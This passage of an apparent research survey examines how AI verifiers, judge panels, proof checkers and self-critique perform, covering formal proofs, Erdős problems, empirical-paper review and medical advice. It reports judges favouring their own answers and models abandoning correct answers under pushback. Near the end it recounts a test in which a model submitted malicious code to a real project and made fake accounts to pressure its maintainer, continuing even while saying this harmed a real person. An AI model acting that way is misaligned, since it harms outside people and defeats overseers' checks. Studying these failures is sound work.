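Liu and Iyengar both studied MATH-500, and their results suggest that models are more likely to accept a wrong solution they read than to arrive at the same wrong answer themselves. In one study, a third of wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges. In the other, four models solved the problems independently, and they were unanimous on only about one in eleven of the problems their panel got wrong. The studies used different models, so the comparison is rough. If it holds, asking models to solve a mathematics problem independently would be a better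 check than asking them to criticize a finished solution, though that option doesn't exist for proofs and essays.

Weaver combined verdicts and still reported large gains. Its setting favored weighting more than Kohli's did, because its verifiers ranged from useful to worthless and there was much to gain from ignoring the bad ones. All nine of Kohli's judges had error rates between 28% and 36% on MNLI, so there was little to gain from telling them apart. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also found very low average correlations between their verifiers' scores, from 0.02 to 0.04. Accurate verifiers have to agree often, so such low correlations are mostly a sign that many of the 33 verifiers carried little information, and they don't show that the verifiers erred independently. The judges among them clearly shared mistakes on MATH-500.

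Weaver also only had to choose among answers to the same question. If all its verifiers were too lenient on a topic, every answer to a question on that topic would score higher and the ranking could stay the same. The same leniency could lead a verifier to accept a wrong answer if it had to accept or reject each answer on its own. But comparing answers doesn't remove every shared mistake. The judges on RewardBench chose between two responses, and their errors were as correlated as on the other tests.

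Adding a different model to the panel helps only if that model judges the disputed cases well. *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution* (2026) examined close votes, where one more verdict could change the outcome. Another verdict from the same model changed accuracy by 0.0 points in 59 such cases, while a verdict from a different model raised it by 24.2 points. When the two models swapped roles, the outside verdict lowered accuracy by 11.2 points. In a test on code with only 14 close cases, a verifier about as accurate overall as the panel lowered accuracy on those cases by 24.5 points. In another test, a verifier far more accurate than the panel raised it by 17.5 points.

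## New theorems and empirical papers reviewed by models

Researchers could score the panels in the last section because they already had the correct labels. Nobody has such labels for a new theorem or empirical paper, although a mistake in either is still a matter of fact. Experts can find these mistakes, but slowly. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a set of research problems for which thirty referees read 39 submitted proofs, with two or three referees for each proof. This work has to be repeated for every new system. Anyone without that much expert time has to rely on formal proof checkers, critiques by models, or both.

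### What a proof checker settles

Lean, which the Magenta team used for its olympiad proofs, checks every step of a formal proof without relying on a model's judgment. But it cannot confirm that the theorem in the file is the one the author meant to prove.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, gives a short example of a formal statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false. It says that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed and would reject only an attempt to prove it.

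A translation error that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a translation model that was given the deliberately false step that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable.

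A Lean proof replaces review of the argument, but a person or model still has to read the formal statement and the paper's statement of the theorem to check that they match.

### The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), according to AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed ETH in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n on-off switches can be set to meet every condition on a list, where each condition involves three switches. Trying all the settings takes 2ⁿ attempts. According to ETH, every algorithm needs at least about 2^(cn) steps on the hardest cases, for some fixed c above zero.

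Both companies' papers give an algorithm that takes

2^O(n · log log n / √log n)

steps. The factor log log n / √log n shrinks toward zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any fixed c, which refutes the hypothesis.

Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) compares the papers with the Lean files. OpenAI's file proves a slightly slower running time than its paper does, with (log log n)² in place of log log n. That factor also shrinks to zero, so the formal theorem still refutes ETH. Anthropic's file proves the main theorem for a theoretical model of a computer, while the paper gives the running time on an ordinary one. In November, an outside researcher, Carlos Toledo, reported checks that close the gap between the two kinds of machine for both proofs. Claude agents wrote the connecting steps, some of which are still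 in prose.

Anthropic's paper describes its Lean proof as "written by AI models and reviewed by other instances of the same models". Models also compared the Lean proof with the printed one. This is self-critique, and copies of one model are likely to repeat one another's mistakes. Such mistakes matter much less here than in the olympiad proofs, because Lean checks the argument itself. The reviewers could still accept a formal statement that differs from the printed one. Anthropic kept the statement file short so that a reader could compare the two, but when it published the paper it knew of no person who had. Totó Busnello, a volunteer, has since read both companies' formal statements by hand, but without comparing them with the papers.

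Models are not especially good at this kind of comparison. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells formal verification, cite a study in which an agent got 89.5% of graduate-level statements to compile in Lean but produced faithful ones only 60.5% of the time. In another study they cite, models wrote formal specifications for programs, and model judges missed a quarter of the faulty ones. Catching about 75% would be a respectable starting point for the any-flaw rule if the judges' misses were independent, but they probably aren't, given the evidence from panels.

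### How much is left to compare

The size of the remaining task varies widely. One of the theorems that OpenAI released in October 2026 concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Its formal statement takes nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the function. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that this leaves little room for error. By contrast, the statement of the classification of finite simple groups, whose enormous proof the company Axiom formalized, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions written by AI. According to Xena, the best evidence that these definitions are right is that Lean accepts the proof. This is reasonable, because a wrong definition of one of the groups would probably make the theorem false, and Lean would then reject any proof of it.

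Some mismatches between a paper and its Lean code are easy to find. OpenAI's release included 290 results with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. For Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, the main theorem in the Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. A model or a person who reads both can notice this in minutes, but a paper can come with Lean code without anyone having compared the two.

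A Lean proof can verify a theorem without verifying the printed argument for it. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examined OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. They found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the proof in the paper. A model translating a proof into Lean can change its meaning to make the code compile, so a faulty step in the printed proof may not appear in the Lean version. This matters a good deal to readers who want to learn the method or reuse a lemma, but little to those who only want to know whether a faithfully stated theorem is true.

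Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving ambiguity in mathematical text is, in general, even harder than the halting problem (deciding whether a program will ever stop), which no computer can solve in every case. Because the theorem covers all possible texts, it rules out a perfect general translator but not a dependable reading of one nine-line statement.

Without a Lean proof, the whole argument still depends on human or model review. Leech and colleagues counted three withdrawn proofs and 14 repaired ones within days of OpenAI's release, which covered 372 open problems. The three withdrawn papers had no Lean code, and a sign error led to their withdrawal.

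Proof checkers can also contain bugs, and they fail in a way that resembles judge panels. In July 2026, a repository appeared with a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted because of a bug in its kernel, the small program that does the final checking. de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the false proof also passed an older version of nanoda, a separately written checker, but only because nanoda had an unrelated bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean because its developers had copied that part of Lean's design. Adding an independent checker means a false proof must exploit two different bugs to pass, but this protection is lost when the second checker inherits the first one's bug.

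### Gemini on open Erdős problems

Google DeepMind tried the other approach, using a model's own critiques to choose which proofs are worth an expert's time. The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems and conjectures, which Thomas Bloom catalogs in an online database. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) describes how, in December 2025, the team gave all 700 problems then marked "Open" to Aletheia, an agent built on Gemini Deep Think. Aletheia writes a solution, checks it in ordinary mathematical prose, and revises it. The team decided against using Lean because only a tiny part of the research literature has been formalized and many of the database's statements are flawed if read literally.

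Mathematicians then graded the answers that had passed Aletheia's own check. Non-specialists narrowed the pool quickly to 27 candidates, and specialists examined those closely.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that passed Aletheia's check | 212 |
| Of these, answers that people could mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and addressing the intended problem | 13 |
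| Of these, apparently new | 5 |

Of the 200 answers that passed the check, 63 (just under a third) were technically correct. The other 137 were fundamentally flawed.

The team could not grade the remaining 488 responses, so the false-alarm rate is unknown, but the catch rate was at most 78%. If all 488 were flawed answers, Aletheia produced 625 flawed answers and accepted 137 of them, or 22%. If some of the 488 were correct or offered no solution, there were fewer flawed answers, so the false-acceptance rate was higher and the catch rate lower.

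Repeating the check could have helped in principle. At best, the checker accepts every correct answer and 22% of flawed ones. If its errors were independent, each further acceptance would multiply the odds that an answer is correct by about 4.6. The share of accepted answers that are correct would then rise from 31.5% after one check to about 68% after two and about 91% after three. The actual gain would almost certainly have been smaller, since repeated checks of olympiad proofs performed far worse than independence predicts.

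No number of such checks would have fixed the next loss in the table, where 50 of the 63 technically correct answers solved a problem that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one. Some of the statements contained mistakes in transcription or in Erdős's own writing. More often, a technical term had several valid meanings, such as two kinds of convolution, and Aletheia chose the wrong one because nobody had given it the conventions stated on the website. A critic that reads the same text, and any copies of that critic, will probably choose the same meaning. Lean would also accept a correct proof of the wrong problem. A perfect test of correctness would have passed all 63 answers, although only 13 (21%) were useful.

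Problem 75 shows that the missing information can lie far outside the text. Aletheia correctly solved a nontrivial problem, whose wording the database had copied accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős. But the team learned from outside experts that Erdős had misstated the problem in that paper.

Novelty took even longer to establish than correctness. For five of the 13 useful answers, Aletheia had found a solution already in print. For three more, it had produced a proof that people later found in the literature. The final search reduced the number of apparently new solutions from nine to five, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) counts only four. Feng and colleagues judged that none of the five would make a research paper alone. These results are a year old, and models have since solved much harder problems, but the difficulty of establishing intended meaning does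 not depend on a model's skill at proofs.

### A stricter checker on research proofs

Another system had a much better record. *QED* (2026) describes a group of agents that write and check prose proofs for open research problems. Across 18 projects, a verifier running on GPT-5.5 checked 214 proofs and accepted 17. Specialists in the relevant fields then reviewed those 17 and accepted them all.

Seventeen proofs is a small sample. Even if 16% of the proofs this verifier accepts were wrong, 17 in a row would be correct about 5% of the time. The count also covers only accepted proofs, so a verifier that wrongly rejected many of the other 197 could have the same record as an accurate one. The comparison with Aletheia is still encouraging, because the verifier accepted 8% of its proofs, compared with 30% of Aletheia's responses, and the experts found nothing wrong with the proofs it accepted.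 The newer model and the stricter check may both have contributed.

In economic theory, *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) used OpenAI's Codex to attack proofs and treated each complaint as a lead to follow up. Many complaints were false alarms, such as objections to a notational convention or demands for a more general result than anyone needed. A person had to sort them, and the paper does not measure how well that worked. Its greater concern is errors that never produce a complaint, such as a flawed lemma that both the model writing the proof and the model attacking it accept. Numerical checks can also fail without warning. Each simulation used a single random seed, so a supporting result might have been luck.

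*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, makes the related point that model screening, expert review and kernel checking support different claims. A list of "solved" Erdős problems that mixes the three is hard to interpret. Screening narrows a search, and a kernel check establishes that a formal statement is true, but experts still have to judge whether that statement is the interesting one.

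### Errors in empirical papers

An empirical paper has no equivalent of Lean, but many of its claims are still true or false. A paper might report that it used census data on the same places over several years, ran a certain regression, and found that a policy raised some outcome by 15 percentage points with a p-value of 0.02. A reviewer can check each of those claims against the data and code.

Between January and April 2026, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's project at the University of Zurich generated 1,000 papers estimating the effects of policies around the world. The researchers could not afford to have people review them all, so in *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026) they wrote a codebook of error types called CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects) and built a benchmark that measures recall, the share of known errors a model reports. Recall is like a catch rate, except that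 it counts errors instead of flawed answers.

Recall rose quickly. The table also includes calculations of how many independent reviews it would take to catch 99% of errors under the any-flaw rule, and how many sound papers those reviews would reject. The second calculation assumes, for illustration, that each review has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a sound paper.

| Best models | Recall of one review | Independent reviews needed for 99% | Sound papers rejected |
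|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | about 30% | 13 | 49% |
| February 2026 | about 83% | 3 | 14% |
| July 2026 | 99% | 1 | 5% |

One good critic is clearly better than many weak ones on errors like these. The thirteen early reviews would match a single review by the July model, Codex 5.6 Sol, only if they missed errors independently of one another, and even then they would reject about half of all sound papers. Progress between early 2025 and July 2026 therefore removed most of the reason to combine reviews on this test.

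However, the 99% applies to papers with a single known error. Recall falls when a paper contains several errors, as poor papers usually do. A model that finds each of five errors with probability 0.99 finds all of them 95% of the time, but at a probability of 0.8 it would find all five only a third of the time. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott ran the main test on 80 combinations of model and settings, the test with two errors on 18, and a test of repeatability on ten. The two smaller tests do not yet include every new model.

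Precision, the share of reported errors that are real, matters as much as recall to people reading the reports. The researchers had an expert judge the validity of findings from Codex 5.5, which had the best recall when they chose it. The precision figures therefore describe Codex 5.5, while the 99% recall comes from a newer model. A reviewer can raise its recall by flagging more possible errors, so we can't safely assume that the newer model is as precise.

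### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

Researchers practically have to plant an error to know that a paper contains exactly one, because real papers rarely come with a complete list of their faults. Planting gives a reliable count and allows a fair comparison between models, because they all face the same errors. The steep rise in recall is good evidence that models have become much better reviewers.

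This result is weaker evidence that they find 99% of the errors in ordinary papers. Somebody had to think of each planted error, and CRED covers only the types in its codebook, which Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott do not claim is complete. Planting an error can also make a paper contradict itself. If someone changes a number in a table but not in the text that discusses it, a careful reader can spot the conflict without understanding the economics. An author's honest mistake usually carries through the data, the analysis and the conclusions, so they still agree with each other.

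Recall on planted errors may not carry over to papers written by AI, because a model's real errors often come from its own misunderstanding and planted errors do not. Models can also be more lenient toward their own errors, as the medical-image study found. A model that chose an unsuitable statistical method because it thought the method was right may approve the same choice as a reviewer. Recall could therefore be near 99% on planted errors but much lower on the model's own. A convincing test would have experts independently look for faults in a sample of the 1,000 generated papers, then count how many of those faults the models had also reported.

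### Reading the same work twice

Repeated review can find more errors, but it also adds many false reports. Wizwand's *Error Discovery on 30 artifacts*, a public table of benchmark results, compares one round of review with three versions of a two-round procedure. Each piece of work has about five known errors, judging by the average counts below.

| Procedure | Real errors found | False reports | Duplicates | Recall | Precision |
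|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 2.64 | 5.23 | 1.43 | 52.9% | 29.7% |
| Two rounds, version a | 2.96 | 9.17 | 3.27 | 59.1% | 19.7% |
| Two rounds, version b | 3.03 | 8.47 | 3.70 | 60.7% | 20.4% |
| Two rounds, version c | 3.10 | 9.70 | 5.60 | 62.0% | 16.8% |

If the second round had the same recall as the first and missed errors independently, the two rounds together would have found about 78% of the errors. The best version found 62%, so the second round missed most of the errors that the first had missed. Each additional real error came with eight to twelve additional false reports. Someone who must not miss an error might accept that, but an author who has to answer every report would probably prefer a single round. The test was small, and it used reviewers well below the level of the best models on CRED.

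Combining different models looks more useful than having one model read a paper twice, mainly because it is cheap. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that groups made up largely of open-weight models were highly cost-effective at detecting errors. This fits the evidence that different models share fewer mistakes than repeated runs of one model. But the saving may not last, since single reviews are getting cheaper too. The lowest price of a review with 50% recall fell about 90-fold in a year, and for 20% recall it fell more than 400-fold in eight months.

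A cheap group of model reviewers could also screen papers first, so that people read only those the models are unsure about. This requires confidence scores that match how often the models are right. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found the scores too poorly calibrated to identify which papers don't need a human reader.

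## Writing, advice and conduct, where no answer key exists

Whether a story is moving or a reply to a patient is cautious enough depends partly on the reader, while a claim in an empirical paper is true or false even if nobody has checked it. Researchers can compare a model's assessments with those of readers or experts, but people disagree, and many studies use another model's assessments instead because they are cheaper.

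### What repetition cannot average out

A critique's score for a text can be modeled as the sum of the score expert readers would give, a bias that all the critiques share, and a random error. Averaging the scores from many critiques reduces the random error but not the shared bias.

Suppose experts would give an essay 7 out of 10 and a padded version of it 6.5, but a model adds two points for length. The model then rates the padded version 1.5 points higher on average. If the random error in the comparison has a standard deviation of one point, about nineteen of twenty critiques will prefer the padded version. They may give different reasons, such as depth or richer examples, and their agreement will look like strong evidence. If the model adds only one point for length, averaging twenty critiques instead of using one raises the chance of preferring the padded version from 69% to 99%.

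The other combination methods don't help either. Answer voting can't be used on essays, and the any-flaw rule would probably reject every draft, since a critic can find something to improve in almost any essay. If the model that scores the final result has the same bias toward length, it will rate the padded essay as an improvement.

### Self-Refine's large gains on dialogue

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one of the best-known papers on self-critique, seems to contradict this, because its gains were largest on tasks without an answer key. The paper introduced the critique-and-revise loop that Mirzaei later tested on mathematics, and ran it for up to four rounds. In one example, a user expresses interest in table tennis, and the model replies that it is a great way to socialize and stay active. The critique is that the reply contains no information about the game, and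 the revised reply includes a mention of quick reflexes and a question about whether the user has played before.

The results for GPT-4 were as follows.

| Task | First output | After Self-Refine | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 25.4 | 74.6 | preference |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 3.8 | 36.2 | preference |
| Inventing acronyms | 30.4 | 56.0 | preference |
| Making code readable | 27.4 | 56.2 | preference, or GPT-4's assessment of variable names |
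| Using all of 20–30 given concepts | 15.0 | 45.0 | concepts covered |
| Making code faster | 27.3 | 36.0 | programs optimized |
| Mathematics | 92.9 | 93.1 | problems solved |

The two dialogue figures add up to 100 for each of the three models tested, so they show how often the judge preferred the original reply and how often it preferred the revised one. The reported gain of 49.2 points means the judge preferred the revised reply about three times in four. If revision made no difference, each figure would be 50%, so the gain is twice the distance from an even split and isn't comparable with a gain in problems solved.

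People blindly compared a subset of the outputs, and GPT-4 stood in for human preference. Madaan and colleagues report that GPT-4's preferences correlated with people's at 71% for dialogue, 82% for sentiment and 68% for acronyms. They call the dialogue result a "GPT-4 preference score", which could mean that GPT-4 judged the replies or that it wrote them. If GPT-4 was the judge, the same model wrote the reply, criticized it, revised it and chose the winner.

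The preference for revised dialogue is probably real, given the human comparisons, but a model can improve a reply without judging it accurately. The critique prompt names qualities such as being engaging, and most short replies could have more of them, so nearly any revision that adds them helps. In mathematics, the model has to detect the error, and ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain rose to more than 5 points.

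Later work attributed at least one of the gains to an incomplete first prompt. Huang, Chen and colleagues repeated the task of using all the given concepts with the full requirement in the first prompt, and self-correction then lowered the score. Some of the dialogue gain might also disappear if the first prompt asked for an engaging and informative reply. The content of the feedback mattered on some tasks. On sentiment reversal, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. GPT-3.5's acronym scores were much closer, at 56.4, 54.0 and 48.0.

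Self-Refine also uses one critique per round, so its results don't show what combining many critiques would do. *Writer-R1* (2026) compares direct answering, general feedback and feedback based on explicit criteria for six writer models, and reports that the criteria raised scores. The models averaged between 0.68 and 2.45 revisions per request. The higher scores show that the drafts moved toward the criteria, but not that readers liked them more. In *LLM Review* (2026), several agents criticize one another's stories, but each revises without seeing the others' new drafts. This is meant to keep the stories from becoming alike, which is a greater risk when every writer follows the same advice. Neither paper tests whether human readers prefer stories revised with twenty critiques to stories revised with one. The claim that combining critiques fails for fiction and essays is therefore a prediction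 from how shared preferences work, and no direct test has confirmed it.

### Models that rank their own answers higher

Shared preferences matter most in self-critique, where the writer and the critic have the same ones. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan et al., 2026) measured the effect with 620 clinical questions from practicing US physicians. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family, answered every question. Each model then ranked all eight answers, which were shown in random order without the writers' names.

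To separate bias from quality, the researchers subtracted the place each writer gave its own answer from the average place the seven other judges gave it. A positive difference means the writer was more generous than the other judges. All eight models favored their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. The published figures imply the following average places for five of the models.

| Model | Place given by the other seven | Place given by itself | Difference |
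|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6 | 1.4 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.32 |

Some of this apparent self-preference may reflect uncertainty rather than favoritism. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a judge often chooses its own worse answer because the question is hard for it and its vote is close to a guess. They replaced the judge's answer with an equally poor one from another model and measured how often the judge voted for the replacement. When they repeated four earlier studies, this uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

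The remaining excess preference for their own worse answers was larger in stronger models on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests. The smallest Qwen2.5 models showed none, while those with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters showed 4.9, 9.2 and 11.9 points. These are older models, and three other models decided by vote which answers were worse.

Uncertainty can't explain most of the medical result. A judge that ranked at random would give every answer an average rank of 4.5. Random ranking would raise Qwen 3.8 27B's answers, so its small preference may be noise, but it would lower Claude Opus 5's answers. Random ranking also can't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol ranks itself near the top when the other judges rank it in the middle.

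A simpler explanation is that a model writes the kind of answer it rates highly, so it would favor its own work without recognizing it. Consistent with this, showing the writers' names slightly reduced the average self-preference, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on 200 of the questions. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed writing style as a factor by having ten models judge sets of story constraints chosen from a shared pool. Without labels, self-preference disappeared. Sets scored higher when labeled as the judge's own and lower when labeled as another's, whoever had chosen them. The two studies disagree about labels, possibly because the first showed real model names and the second only marked a set as the judge's own or not.

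Using a panel of different models reduces the effect of self-preference. GPT-5.6 Sol ranks its own answers 2.94 places higher than the other seven judges do, but including its rankings in the eight-judge average moves those answers up by only 0.37 places. Averaging twenty critiques by GPT-5.6 Sol alone would presumably leave nearly all of the 2.94-place difference.

But a panel's judges can also share a preference that experts don't have. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the ranking, after adjusting for which model wrote it. Longer answers may be more complete, and only experts could settle whether they deserve the higher rank. The physicians' review was still incomplete, so the study can't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol or the other seven judges agreed more with clinical opinion.

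### Panels compared with clinicians

Some studies of medical advice directly test aggregation against human judgment. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) had three models judge replies to users showing signs of psychosis. It measured agreement with the human consensus by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Gemini scored 0.75, Qwen 0.68 and Kimi 0.56, while a majority vote of the three scored 0.74. The vote was better than Qwen or Kimi but no better than Gemini alone.

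In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four model judges decided whether answers showed appropriate uncertainty. On 50 items that clinicians also rated, all four were more lenient than the stricter clinician, and using more judges did not bring the verdicts closer to the clinicians'. A shared preference among the judges would produce this result, though 50 items is a small sample and the comparison of ways to combine judges was exploratory. *AI Consilium* (2026) compares five model judges with clinicians on eleven criteria. The best judge reproduced the human ratings on only some criteria, and combining judges improved agreement only a little.

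Other results favor panels. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 studies in which model judges agreed with experts between 66% and 96% of the time, with panels near the top of that range. A panel of three reached 90% on questions about lung-cancer care. But the studies used different tasks, so the panels may have had easier ones. Agreement also varies considerably with the choice of experts. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51%.

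*PatientAgentBench* (2026) reports that a panel's scores for health agents were within one level of a clinician's 79–93% of the time, depending on the criterion. Clinicians were within one level of each other 63–93% of the time. A panel this close to clinicians could be useful, but the comparison doesn't show that the panel did better than its best member.

Agreement between humans is also an unstable standard for judging models. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) compared how scoring guides written by clinicians and by models ranked ten outputs per case. It used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. In the first four experiments, median tau was 0.47–0.57 between clinicians and 0.34–0.44 between clinicians and models. In the last three, it was 0.38–0.43 between clinicians and 0.42–0.46 between clinicians and models. The gap closed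 partly because the models improved, but more because clinicians agreed less with each other as the outputs became more similar in quality.

### Splitting a judgment into items

Many evaluators now replace one overall judgment with a rubric, a list of criteria to check one by one. "Is this good advice?" might become "Does it tell the patient to call an ambulance?" and "Does it ask about other medicines?" If each item has a clear answer, random errors can cancel out again.

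Rubrics make judges agree more. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes CheckEval, a 2025 method that replaced ratings with yes-or-no checklists and raised the average agreement among twelve model judges by 0.45. This is raw agreement, and part of the increase comes from having fewer options. Two judges who answer at random agree half the time on a yes-or-no question but a fifth of the time on a five-point scale.

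Judges can agree more with each other without agreeing more with people. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this with five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on three datasets with human ratings, covering news summaries, medical conversations and everyday dialogue. They split the rubrics into 75 smaller criteria, found the ones the judges disagreed on most, and had a model rewrite them more clearly. As a control, the model also rewrote the same number of other criteria, chosen at random.

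On the summaries, rewriting the disputed criteria raised the judges' agreement with each other from 0.577 to 0.646 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement with the expert ratings changed by −0.007 (95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). Rewriting the random criteria barely changed the judges' agreement with each other. It left them slightly closer to the experts than rewriting the disputed ones did, but that difference could be chance. On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. The clearer wording seems to have made the judges interpret the criteria more alike without bringing them closer to the experts' interpretation.

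Splitting the rubric without rewriting it didn't help either, since agreement among judges fell slightly on the summaries and the medical conversations. Han and Kim had also planned to check some criteria with simple programs, such as one that detects repeated phrases, but the model that edited the rubrics found none of the 75 criteria suitable for any of the four available programs.

Judges show some self-preference even on fully objective criteria. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used criteria that a program can verify, such as whether a text contains no commas or whether code passes a test, and measured how often judges marked failed criteria as satisfied. On the code tests, GPT-5 made this mistake about 20 times as often with its own programs as with those of unrelated models. It was also the most accurate judge,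 with 97% of its verdicts correct, so the ratio compares small error rates. On the text instructions, a majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced but did not eliminate self-preference.

They found a similar problem on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with 48,562 criteria, many of them subjective. Self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points, and criteria about communication were more vulnerable than those about accuracy. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, however, was harder on its own answers than on others'. The reference judgments came from a majority vote of five models, so these figures measure departures from that panel's opinion, not from physicians'.

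Whether splitting restores the benefit of combining verdicts therefore depends on the items. In the psychosis study, the three-model vote had a kappa of 0.97 with the human consensus on whether a reply failed to refer the user to help, which is close to a matter of fact. The kappa was only 0.34 on whether the reply embellished the user's beliefs, which takes interpretation. Someone also has to choose the items and their weights, and a story can be dull even if it satisfies every item.

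A better judge may help more than a longer list. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared judges with 135 physicians, split into two groups, on 82,500 rubric decisions. The average score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.759 for GPT-5.1, 0.777 for the small open model Qwen3-8B, and 0.826 for a judge that the benchmark's makers trained for the task.

### Moral instructions and repeated doubt

Models can also revise their own prejudiced or offensive answers, which is often called moral self-correction. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tested this on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, BBQ, the questions invite a stereotyped answer but the text doesn't contain the information needed to answer them, so the correct reply is always "unknown". The researchers told the models not to rely on bias or stereotypes and repeated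 the instruction over several rounds. Mistral-7B's share of unbiased answers rose from 58.6% to 87.0% on questions about age and from 69.4% to 88.1% on questions about disability. When the model also reasoned in writing, both figures exceeded 97%.

These gains don't show that the model could recognize its own biased answers. A model could get a perfect score on BBQ by always answering "unknown". In a second test, the models continued offensive prompts and then revised their continuations to make them less toxic. Mistral-7B's revisions reduced toxicity more often than it correctly picked the less toxic of two of its own continuations. As in Self-Refine's dialogue task, the instruction specified the goal, and the model could get closer to it without judging its own output accurately. Self-correction reduced Mistral-7B's toxicity from 0.053 to 0.043, while feedback from another model reduced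 it to 0.022.

An instruction can also push a model away from a good answer. In the FlipFlop experiment, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023, *Are You Sure?*) asked ten models questions from seven classification tasks and then challenged their answers. Across 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17% on average. The drop depended heavily on the wording of the challenge. It was 7.2 points after "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and 22.9 after "I don't think so, are you sure?"

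All ten models changed wrong answers more readily than correct ones when challenged, so their changes reflected some knowledge of which answers were wrong. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its correct ones. Its accuracy still fell by 6.4 points, because it started at 88.4% and had few wrong answers to fix.

These models are several generations old, and further training on simulated challenges reduced one model's losses by 60%. The experiment could measure the damage only because it had an answer key. When a user questions a cover letter or a piece of personal advice, the model may replace a good version with a worse one, and there is no score to show it. Repeating the challenge doesn't average out the pressure, because every repetition pushes the model in the same direction.

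### Verdicts that do not guide conduct

A correct verdict on an agent's conduct is useful only if the agent also acts on it. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The UK's AI Security Institute describes the case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) and says no real-world harm resulted.

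In the full technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation. They gave the model a summary of its work from just before the attack, with up to 16 added pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then either let it continue its task or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test. Once about four pieces of evidence had been added, Mythos 5 said more than half the time that attacking was out of bounds and would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every sample even with all 16. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. For three of those six, the gap between what they said and what they did was not clear when the question was only whether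 the maintainer was real.

Combining more verdicts would not have closed this gap. With all 16 additions, a single verdict was usually correct, so a vote could hardly improve it, and the model attacked anyway. A developer could instead ask for the verdict in a separate request before each risky action and have a program block the action if the verdict is unfavorable. The rule for combining verdicts would then matter again, because with fewer than about four additions, most of Mythos 5's verdicts failed to condemn the attack. A majority vote would therefore tend to allow it. The any-flaw rule would be more likely to block it, but it would also stop some harmless actions. This too is a prediction, because the experiment compared the model's answers with its actions and did not use the answers to control them.

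## Training a model on its own combined verdicts

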